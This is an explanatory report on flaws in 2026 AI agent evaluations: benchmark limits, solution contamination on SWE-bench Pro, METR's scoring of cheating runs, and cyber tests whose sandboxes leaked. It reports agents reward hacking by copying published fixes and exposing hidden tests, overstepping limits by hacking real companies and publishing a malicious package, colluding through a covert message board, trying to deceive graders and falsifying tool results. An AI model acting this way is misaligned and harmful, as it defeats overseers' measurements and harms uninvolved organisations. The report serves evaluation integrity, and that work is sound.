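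Poolside took its competitors' scores from published sources, mostly the developers' own announcements, because it recognized that settings can change scores drastically and didn't want its own setup to bias its rivals' results. As a result, the models in its comparison may have run under very different limits. Its smaller model, Laguna XS.2, scored 35.7% on Terminal-Bench, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 29.8% on the official leaderboard. The 5.9-point lead is almost twice Anthropic's threshold but about the same size as the gain Anthropic saw from removing the cap. Laguna XS.2's 13-point lead over Mistral's Devstral Small 2 would be harder to explain by memory alone.

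Poolside averaged four runs of each benchmark to reduce the effect of chance. It also repaired many tasks, which makes its scores more accurate but less comparable with others. Running many tasks at once had exceeded the download limits of outside software registries, so Poolside stored its own copies of the packages. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, the kernel in Poolside's sandbox didn't report a closed connection in the way a test required, so the test failed whatever the agent did. Poolside changed the test to accept the sandbox's behavior. A developer using a different sandbox might never notice the problem.

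### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since raised the limits. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of them had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In nine others, outside software had changed since the benchmark's release. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, but this reflects all the fixes combined.

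Version 3.0 replaced these with 74 harder tasks, and version 4.0 followed in August 2026. Justin Bauer, who reviews tasks for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that another revision was needed because agents were failing some tasks whose budget was too small for the work. Such a task looks the same as one that is too hard if you see only the score.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers set the new limits with Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with plenty of headroom and then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, devised the method and ran the calibration experiments, so Terminal-Bench's use of the method is not an independent check of Anthropic's findings.

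Every task in version 4.0 has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, so the score depends much less on how quickly an agent works. This helps show what a model can do at all, but the score doesn't favour efficient methods as it would under tighter limits. Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the guaranteed allocation but low enough to prevent unlimited use of resources. For version 2.0 it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amounts, because this removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure errors without significantly changing the score.

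Even with longer time limits, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum response length. It used 21.6 billion tokens (units of text) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer responses, and they say it might have helped. Sonnet 5's score may therefore partly reflect how they configured its model calls.

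The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8. They removed two because all the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused to do them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved problems with quality or compatibility. The following table compares the scores that Terminal-Bench published for version 3.0 with those on Snorkel AI's page for version 4.0. It includes only models that used the same scaffold both times.

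| Model and scaffold | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 33.8% | 44.5% | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 34.4% | 37.3% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 21.1% | 23.6% | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 20.8% | 21.5% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 14.3% | 17.3% | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 14.6% | 12.4% | −2.2 |

Most of these changes could be chance, but Fable 5 went from just behind GPT-5.6 Sol to 7 points ahead. The new limits may have helped Fable 5 more, but the comparison can't confirm this because the set of tasks also changed and the models' reasoning settings may have differed. For example, removing tasks that models refused would raise the score of a model that had often refused them. Running several developers' models on the same tasks under both sets of limits would show more clearly whether the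 new limits help some models more than others.

To keep such versions apart, Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers so that evaluators know what to do with old results. The first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, when anything the agent encounters changes, including the tasks, the wording of instructions and the memory or time limits. Evaluators then have to run the agents again. The second number changes when only the scorer is different, so evaluators can regrade the work they already have. The third number changes for things like documentation, and the old results remain valid.

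Evaluators can regrade a run because, since version 3.0, the harness has saved the files an agent produces and scored them in a separate container. Regrading also saves money, since a full run of version 4.0 cost $9,600 for Sonnet 5 and $6,100 for Opus 5, according to Snorkel AI. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks and updated scorers. Under the numbering rule, evaluators can update their version 4.0 results without rerunning the agents.

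## SWE-bench Pro with and without access to the published fix

SWE-bench Pro tests how well agents fix bugs and add features in real software. The software's developers have published a solution to each of its 731 public tasks, so an agent may be able to copy the answer instead of working it out. In 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding agent, measured how much this affects scores. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed the two main routes to the published fixes.

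### Where an agent can find the answer

SWE-bench Pro follows the design of the original SWE-bench, described in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. Each problem pairs an issue from a GitHub project, such as a bug report, with the pull request (the code change) that resolved it. The agent gets the code as it stood before that change. Hidden tests then check whether the agent has fixed the issue without breaking the rest of the software.

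The original pull request usually stays on GitHub, where anyone can read it. The fix also appears in later releases of the software, which an agent may be able to download from a package registry.

The other main route to the fix is inside the sandbox. Most projects track their code with Git, a program that stores every saved change, or commit. Suppose a project fixed a bug in its 501st commit. A benchmark developer who downloads the project today can set its files back to the 500th commit, which restores the bug. But unless the developer also deletes the later history, the agent can still read the 501st commit. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reports finding this fault in the benchmark's original setup.

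The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this kind of leak "solution contamination". CAISI distinguishes it from "training contamination", where a model was trained on the benchmark's data. Solution contamination can affect even tasks newer than the model, because the agent looks up the answer during the run.

The leak can also distort training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that a model's SWE-bench Pro score rose 20% over one weekend of training, to about 64%, with no similar rise on other benchmarks. The model had been finding reference solutions in the Git history. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same fault in the official SWE-bench images, which the model's developers replaced with corrected ones.

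### What the auditor found in 731 transcripts

Cursor first had a model read 731 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, "Max". Cursor gave this auditor the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed, so it couldn't treat success as a sign of copying. The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix.

In 57% of all transcripts, the agent found the pull request or the repaired file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the Git history. These two figures include failed runs, so they don't add up to the 63%.

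Sometimes the sandbox prompted the agent to search for the fix. In one task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing structured data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the sandbox, but that copy already included the fix. The agent inferred that someone had fixed the bug and began looking for the solution. Another agent found a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests and reference solution.

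Some cases are harder to classify as research or copying. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates agents that retrieve a finished patch from those that search the web for information about the fix. An agent might read a discussion of the bug and then write its own fix, so the 63% depends partly on how the auditor classified such cases.

### The same models with both routes closed

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness. It replaces the project's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks network access, except through a proxy that lets the agent install software from approved package registries.

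Without access to the published fix, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell by 14.1 points. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, a much smaller drop than the audit might suggest. If it had needed the published fix in every run that retrieved one, its score would have fallen to about 32% (37% of 87.1%). The smaller drop suggests that it could have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix without using one.

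Closing the routes also changed how models compared with one another. Jain gives results on SWE-bench Multilingual for 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, including these eight:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Rank among 18, standard to strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 to 3 |
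| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8 to 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 to 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 to 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 11 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 to 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 74.2% | 18 to 15 |

Without access to the published fix, Composer 2.5 drops from the middle of the table to last place, while Opus 4.6 rises seven places even though its score does not improve. Opus 4.8 stays first, but its lead over Opus 4.6 at the same setting shrinks from 14.8 points to 6.0. Someone comparing only the standard scores would have greatly overestimated the progress from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8.

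The exact order of the middle-ranked models is less meaningful, because under the strict harness the models in 8th to 15th place are within 1.9 points of one another and Jain gives no error bars.

### How far to trust Cursor's result

The drop on SWE-bench Pro is unlikely to be due to chance. With 731 tasks, the standard error of the difference for Opus 4.8 Max would be about 2 points even if the two runs were independent.

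Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models compare, and it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code. But Cursor's model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, so it is less likely that Cursor designed the test to favor itself.

The audit is weaker evidence than the rerun, whose scores don't depend on the auditor's judgment. The auditor was a single model, and Jain mentions no human check. CAISI took more precautions when it searched its own transcripts. It showed several reviewer models each run's score and the intended solution, combined their verdicts, and had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported.

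A stricter harness may also remove legitimate help. Cursor's harness blocks online documentation and deletes the project's earlier history, which can show a programmer why the code works as it does. SWE-bench's maintainers chose to remove only the later commits. Still, Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point under Cursor's restrictions, so the missing help seems to have mattered little, at least for that model.

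Faulty tasks may account for some of the drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. If a test checks for something the instructions leave out, an agent that copies the published fix can pass a task that a good programmer would fail.

However, the strict harness may not have blocked every route to the published fix. CAISI caught OpenAI's o3 installing a newer version of the software it was supposed to fix and reading the repaired code. Cursor's harness still allows access to package registries, and Jain describes the network control as a best effort.

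Some of the leakage occurred because Cursor was using old images, copied before SWE-bench's maintainers removed the later commits. The old images matter less for Opus 4.8 Max, which used the web far more often than the Git history. Jain doesn't give a similar breakdown for Composer 2.5.

The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Cursor's model tried to look up the answer more often when it was told to keep working without stopping, so other harnesses may produce a smaller gap. According to LLM Stats, Anthropic's SWE-bench Pro score for Opus 4.8 was 69.2%, which is much closer to Cursor's strict result than to its standard one. But the two companies used different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show how much leakage affected Anthropic's score.

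### Independent checks

The closest check comes from Scale AI, which released SWE-bench Pro, and the AI company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unnamed frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds, which fits Cursor's results. The 114 lost passes are 15.6% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost in Cursor's test.

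CAISI found far less of this behavior in 2025, when it tested five models with internet access on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports that at least 0.1% of runs succeeded through solution contamination. Only o3 passed by using newer code, in two runs. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits but never at the reference fix. CAISI tested older models than Cursor did and used a different benchmark, so comparing the results can't show how much of the increase came from the models.

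Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models are far more prone to this behavior, but some results don't fit that pattern. GPT models generally had smaller gaps in Cursor's own tests. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.8, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs when the network was open. Dan and colleagues had repaired many of the tasks first, which may have given the model less reason to search.

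A count of lookups can be a misleading measure of how much they raise a model's score, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, judged that the model had cheated by reading the fix in the Git history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. A talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026) put its rate of attempts at 25%, without saying how many succeeded. Yet Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point when Cursor blocked access to the fix. The model may have mostly looked up fixes for bugs it could solve anyway, though differences between the harnesses may also explain the contrast. CAIS, which hid the history and blocked GitHub, measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

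Closing the network can lead agents to try other shortcuts. Dan and colleagues allowed the sandbox to contact only the model service. When some agents couldn't download a software component they needed, they forged one outside the code they were submitting. These runs passed when the scorer used the agent's own sandbox but failed when it applied the agent's code changes to a fresh container, which lacked the forged component.

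A model can also recall a fix from its training data when the network is closed. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports patches recalled from memory in tests of Opus 4.8, Composer 2.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on a security benchmark. Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks with the network closed, but the published fixes are older than the model, so recall may have contributed to that score too.

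### Scoring a run that took a forbidden route

When evaluators find that an agent broke the rules, they can count the run as a failure, leave it out or let the result stand. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times. It follows the rules in three runs, succeeding once and failing twice, and passes the other three by reading the hidden tests. Its success rate is 17% (1/6) if the three rule-breaking runs count as failures, 33% (1/3) if they are left out and 67% (4/6) if they count as successes.

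This choice dominated METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

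METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

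| How METR treats cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the two larger figures are well above that limit. Leaving out the cheating runs also removed all the data for several long tasks, which is much of the reason the interval in the second row is so wide. METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, but says the review didn't change its conclusions.

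METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This rule prevents a model from gaining by cheating but can badly underestimate what the model could have done honestly. The same rule would give Opus 4.8 Max about 32% in Cursor's audit, less than half of its score with the routes closed. Closing the route and rerunning the task gives a better estimate of ability, although METR would first have to repair each task the model exploited.

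CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives different advice depending on how common violations are. If they are rare, evaluators can find and discard the affected runs. If they affect many tasks, a grader can check every run and automatically mark those with violations as failures. Discarding many runs could leave an easier set of tasks, as could discarding many crashed runs.

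Evaluators also need to tell the agent which methods they forbid. CAISI found that it had never told models not to look up solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and has since added clearer rules to several benchmarks. Benchmark developers can help by specifying what access an agent should have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned this only by reading their transcripts. It now runs its coding evaluations fully offline.

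## Cyber evaluations of 2026 whose isolation failed

In several cybersecurity evaluations of 2026, the evaluators wrongly believed that their agents were offline. Cursor, by contrast, knew that its standard harness gave agents internet access when it measured how often they copied published fixes. The agents in the cybersecurity evaluations were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Some of them broke into real organizations' systems. The failures also undermined the measurements, because a score for attacking one target without help means little if the agent attacked something else or had help.

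### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review the company began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organizations. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, which neither company noticed until the review.

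In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was supposed to attack. That company shared its name with a real website, so the agent found and attacked the real company instead. In another run, an internal research model couldn't reach its target either, and scanned about 9,000 other targets before breaking into one. In the sixth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

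These runs can't show whether the agent could have beaten the intended target. If the target was unreachable, every agent would have failed, however skilled. The Mythos 5 task may have had a similar fault. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was the intended solution, but if it was, the task was impossible in the offline environment the prompt described.

Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006 covers only break-ins. Those six would hardly change an average score, but the count would miss any run in which an agent looked up a hint online without attacking anyone. Such a run would also be invalid as a test of offline skill.

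In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that the review had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe. The same contractor had built all four evaluations. Isolation also failed that year in tests with Irregular that involved models from Meta and Google. When several developers rely on one contractor, a mistake about its network can affect all of their results.

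### Agents that worked together in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's agents got past working controls, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and let it install software only through an internal service. But the agents shared that service, and it didn't keep their activity separate. They found they could use it to leave messages for one another, and later exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

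METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of these 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

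Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated one. Few agents seem to have realized this. The agents had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a grader would read their transcripts, and they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR didn't closely investigate what the agents finally submitted, so its report doesn't give the number of false passes.

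The transcripts were also less reliable than usual, because in about 7% of those METR reviewed, the agent had falsified the recorded result of at least one tool call. The falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests of the method, but it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and may have missed subtler cases. If OpenAI had used a grader that read transcripts, this kind of tampering could have misled it.

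Discarding every run that used the board wouldn't fix the score because, as with crashed runs, it would leave an easier set of tasks. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Many of the 198 may be impossible, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way.

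Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join. If they had scored higher, an evaluator couldn't have separated the effect of the extra reasoning from the effect of other agents' help.

Earlier results are also in doubt. Agents first left notes for one another in May, during training. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI replaced the service on July 6 and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations the next day. By July 8, agents had found another way to exchange messages.

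### What shared information does to the error bar

The usual standard error assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose instead that n runs fall into groups of m, and that any two results in the same group have a correlation of r. Results in different groups remain independent. Each run then shares some of its variation with m − 1 others, and the variance of the success rate becomes

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)r)

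where p is the success rate. The n runs therefore carry only as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. For 1,200 runs in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,200/10.9, or about 110. The following table shows the effect of other correlations when the success rate is 50%.

| Correlation within groups of 100 | Equivalent number of independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
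| 0 | 1,200 | 1.4 points |
| 0.01 | 603 | 2.0 points |
| 0.1 | 110 | 4.8 points |
| 0.5 | 24 | 10.3 points |

With a correlation of 0.1, an evaluator who treated the runs as independent would report an error bar less than a third of the correct width. Even a very weak correlation matters if the group is large. If all 1,200 agents formed a single group with a correlation of 0.01, their runs would provide only as much information as about 92 independent runs.

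These figures are only illustrative, because the real agents worked in overlapping teams of very different sizes. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents with the same task teamed up, so their attempts weren't independent repeats.

Some agents also reduced their own chances of success to help the others. In one experiment, agents tried to shut down their own target programs to find out whether easier versions would load in their place, although doing so would almost certainly make those agents fail. One agent's failure could therefore make another's success more likely, a negative correlation. A single value of r can't describe all these relationships. To estimate them, an evaluator would need a record of which agents had helped which others.

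### What the models took their environment to be

Internet access doesn't invalidate an evaluation if the evaluator intends it. In its 122 runs of late July 2026, UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to study their live behavior, so any contact with a real website was part of the data. In Anthropic's evaluations, by contrast, agents that contacted real websites had gone outside the test.

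Behavior is also hard to evaluate because a model may act differently if it thinks it is being tested. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent's task is to attack a target, which harms nobody if the target is fictional. An agent that suspects the target is real has a reason to stop. Two equally skilled agents could therefore get different scores, and an agent that attacks freely in a simulation might refuse to attack a real target.

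In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It later withdrew that explanation because the explanation had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. In a fuller analysis, Anthropic found that the three models it studied in depth had interpreted their surroundings differently.

Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, because the names matched and the company was reachable from the exercise's network. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model was much less likely to continue. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realized its mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

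Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It took the date, 2026, and some unfamiliar security certificates as signs that someone had staged the environment. Anthropic showed the results of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognize signs of a real system, but interpreted them differently once it had committed to a plan.

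In another experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from just before the model committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. The model's stated view of its environment was therefore a poor predictor of its actions. Anthropic notes that its edited transcripts can't fully reproduce the original conditions, and that it used language models to classify most of the results.

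OpenAI's agents made a different mistake, which was about how they were scored. METR found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was part of its task, and many wrote that it was out of scope. METR used AI agents to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 seemed to want information about the scorer or access to it.

The harness also affected how the models behaved. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the ordinary ChatGPT harness with its usual instructions. OpenAI had left out such safeguards in July to measure its models' maximum capability, so those runs are a poor guide to how often the models would attack infrastructure in ChatGPT.

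Testing newer models for the same behavior is difficult because they may act differently when they believe the environment is simulated. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on the real internet, but the original incident is a reason not to assume so, because Mythos 5 had falsely stated then that its environment was simulated.

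### Checking the network before a run

Anthropic believes that checking every route to the internet before its evaluations began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. METR's platform, Hawk, automates part of this check by comparing what the evaluator allows the sandbox to reach with the access specified in the task's own files. At its "strict" level, if the files specify internet access and the evaluation allows none, Hawk rejects the task before any of its runs begin and shows an error message naming the setting responsible. Hawk also rejects a task that turns off its network policies or sets its own server for looking up internet addresses.

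This check could catch a misunderstanding like the one between Anthropic and Irregular if the task's files requested the connection. It wouldn't catch a connection that existed only in a contractor's network, outside Hawk's control. The check also doesn't apply at the "standard" level, which Hawk uses unless the evaluator or the platform's operator chooses "strict". At the "standard" level, the same file would run with the internet available.

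Comparing settings wouldn't have exposed OpenAI's problem either, because OpenAI had deliberately given its agents the shared software service. An evaluator has to test the sandbox from inside to find such a route, for example by leaving a harmless file from one sandbox and checking whether it is visible from another. That test might still miss an unknown flaw in a permitted service.

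## Inspect's bridge and the path of a model call out of the sandbox

An offline agent still has to reach the model that drives it, which runs outside the sandbox. For an agent installed in the sandbox, such as Claude Code, Inspect's bridge sends the model calls out and changes some of them. UK AISI revised the bridge many times in 2026, and earlier versions differ in several ways from the version documented in late 2026.

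### One request, step by step

Suppose Claude Code is fixing a bug in a container with no network. Normally it sends its model calls to Anthropic's servers. For the evaluation, a setting redirects them to port 13131 on "localhost", the name every computer uses for itself. Here it means the container, where a small proxy listens for requests. UK AISI describes the path from there:

1. Claude Code sends the proxy a request containing the conversation so far, its list of tools and its preferred settings.
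2. The proxy relays the request to Inspect on the host.
3. Inspect picks the model, replaces some of the settings and adds the API key, the secret code that gives access to the provider's service.
4. Inspect calls the provider and logs the request and the response.
5. Inspect returns the response through the proxy in the format that Claude Code expects.

If the response asks for a command, Claude Code runs it in the container and includes the output in its next request.

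None of this requires the container to have a network. The local address works without one, and Inspect can already run commands and read files in the container from outside.

The API key stays on the host. An agent that obtained it could make model calls that Inspect didn't log, or ask a stronger model for the answer. This protection covers only the keys that Inspect uses. If the evaluator puts another credential in the container, for example in the agent's environment variables, the agent can read it.

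Any program in the container can call the bridge, including a script the agent has written. By default, Inspect can't distinguish these calls from the agent's own, but it logs them and answers them only with a model the evaluator chose. UK AISI therefore warns evaluators not to make the grader available under a name the agent can request. An agent with access to the grader could keep revising its answer until the grader approved it.

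The proxy accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Inspect translates between them, so an evaluator can run an OpenAI model inside Claude Code. According to Meridian Labs, Inspect's usual limits on time and tokens still apply.

### Which settings reach the model

Besides the conversation, a request contains instructions and settings for the model. Inspect treats them differently:

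| Part of the agent's request | What Inspect does by default |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions), tools, tool choice, response format, stop sequences, seed | Passes them on |
| Token limit, temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort | Drops them and uses the evaluator's settings or the provider's defaults |
| Processing tier, storage and shortening of the conversation by the provider | Follows the evaluator's settings |
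| Headers (extra fields sent along with the request) | Drops all but one, which concerns compression |
| Tools that run on the provider's servers | Withholds them unless the evaluator grants them |

UK AISI drops the token limit, temperature and reasoning effort because agents choose them for the model in their own configuration, which may not be the one under test. For example, an agent might limit each response to 1,000 tokens because its usual model answers briefly. A model that reasons at length could reach that limit before answering, and so appear unable to do a task it is capable of.

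The drawback is that the agent no longer runs as its maker ships it. For example, if Claude Code requests high reasoning effort but the evaluator doesn't set it, the model runs at the provider's default, which might be medium. The score is then for a combination of agent and settings that Claude Code's users might never see.

Changing the reasoning effort can have a large effect on scores or almost none. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. On 50 OSWorld tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 33.6% at low effort and 57.6% at medium. It also finished sooner at medium effort, in 268 seconds per task instead of 492, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both levels but took about twice as long at medium. These tests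 didn't use Inspect's bridge, so they don't show how much the bridge changes scores.

Evaluators can keep the agent's token limit, temperature and reasoning effort by setting forward_generation_config to true. Any values they set in Inspect still take precedence. In the Claude Code example, the model would then run at high effort. If the evaluator had set low effort in Inspect, it would run at low effort with or without forwarding.

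Forwarding makes sense for testing a product with the model its maker intended. When an evaluator compares several models in one scaffold, forwarding can again apply settings chosen for a different model. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly avoids that problem and the uncertainty of a provider's default.

Even with forwarding, Inspect drops most headers, because they can change the billing, limits or behavior of the host's requests. Anthropic uses one header to turn on experimental features, such as a form of context management. An evaluator can permit particular header values, an option that UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) dates to October 15, or turn on the features in Inspect's own model settings. Inspect also refuses requests that rely on OpenAI to store earlier turns, because the bridge doesn't store responses. The agent has to send the whole conversation each time instead.

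### Claude Code's calls to a smaller model

In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung recorded Claude Code's traffic and found that it uses a large model such as Claude Opus 4.5 for some work and a cheaper one such as Claude Haiku 4.5 for other work. When Sung asked about a codebase, Claude Code also started a sub-agent, a helper with its own instructions and tools, to explore the files.

On the bridge, these requests arrive with different model names. If the evaluator has assigned a name to a particular model, Inspect uses that model. Otherwise, it uses the model under test. In an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a background request for Claude Haiku 5.5 would by default go to Opus 5.5. Inspect warns once about each unknown name, and the transcript records the name that the agent requested, so an evaluator can find these substitutions.

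Inspect SWE produces the same result in a different way. Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* lists separate options for the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku roles and for sub-agents, and all four default to the main model. To send the background work to Haiku, an evaluator has to set the Haiku option.

The substitution can make a run more expensive. Suppose the background calls read 200,000 tokens in each run, and the price per million tokens is $1 for the small model and $5 for the model under test. The calls would cost $1.00 per run instead of $0.20, which adds $400 over 500 runs. They may also be slower, leaving the agent less of its time limit for other work.

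The agent's work may change too. If the model under test is stronger than Haiku, it might explore the code more thoroughly and raise the score above what Claude Code's users could expect. A weaker model could have the opposite effect. UK AISI doesn't report how large these effects are.

Still, the default is better for comparing models, because every model call goes to the model under test and the score doesn't depend on a second model. If an evaluator tested an open-weight model in Claude Code and sent the background work to Haiku, some of the success might be due to Haiku. Assigning the model names separately is better for measuring the product as a whole.

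Assigning names can also make calls lose the settings the evaluator chose for the tested model. This happens if the evaluator assigns the model's own name to it as a plain text name. Some of the agent's calls could then run at a different reasoning effort from the rest, although they all go to the same model.

Older results may have been produced under different routing rules. From version 0.3.264, released on September 16, 2026, the bridge matched a bare model name to the provider whose request format the agent was using, so a request for Haiku could reach Haiku. Since version 0.3.277, released on October 6, the bridge has sent requests with unknown model names to the model under test. Updating Inspect between two runs of an evaluation might therefore have changed which model did the background work, unless the agent's settings already sent every request to the main model.

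The scaffold can also change. By default, Inspect SWE downloads the current stable version of Claude Code unless the container already includes it. A rerun months later may use new prompts and tools, so evaluators who need to reproduce a score should specify the version number.

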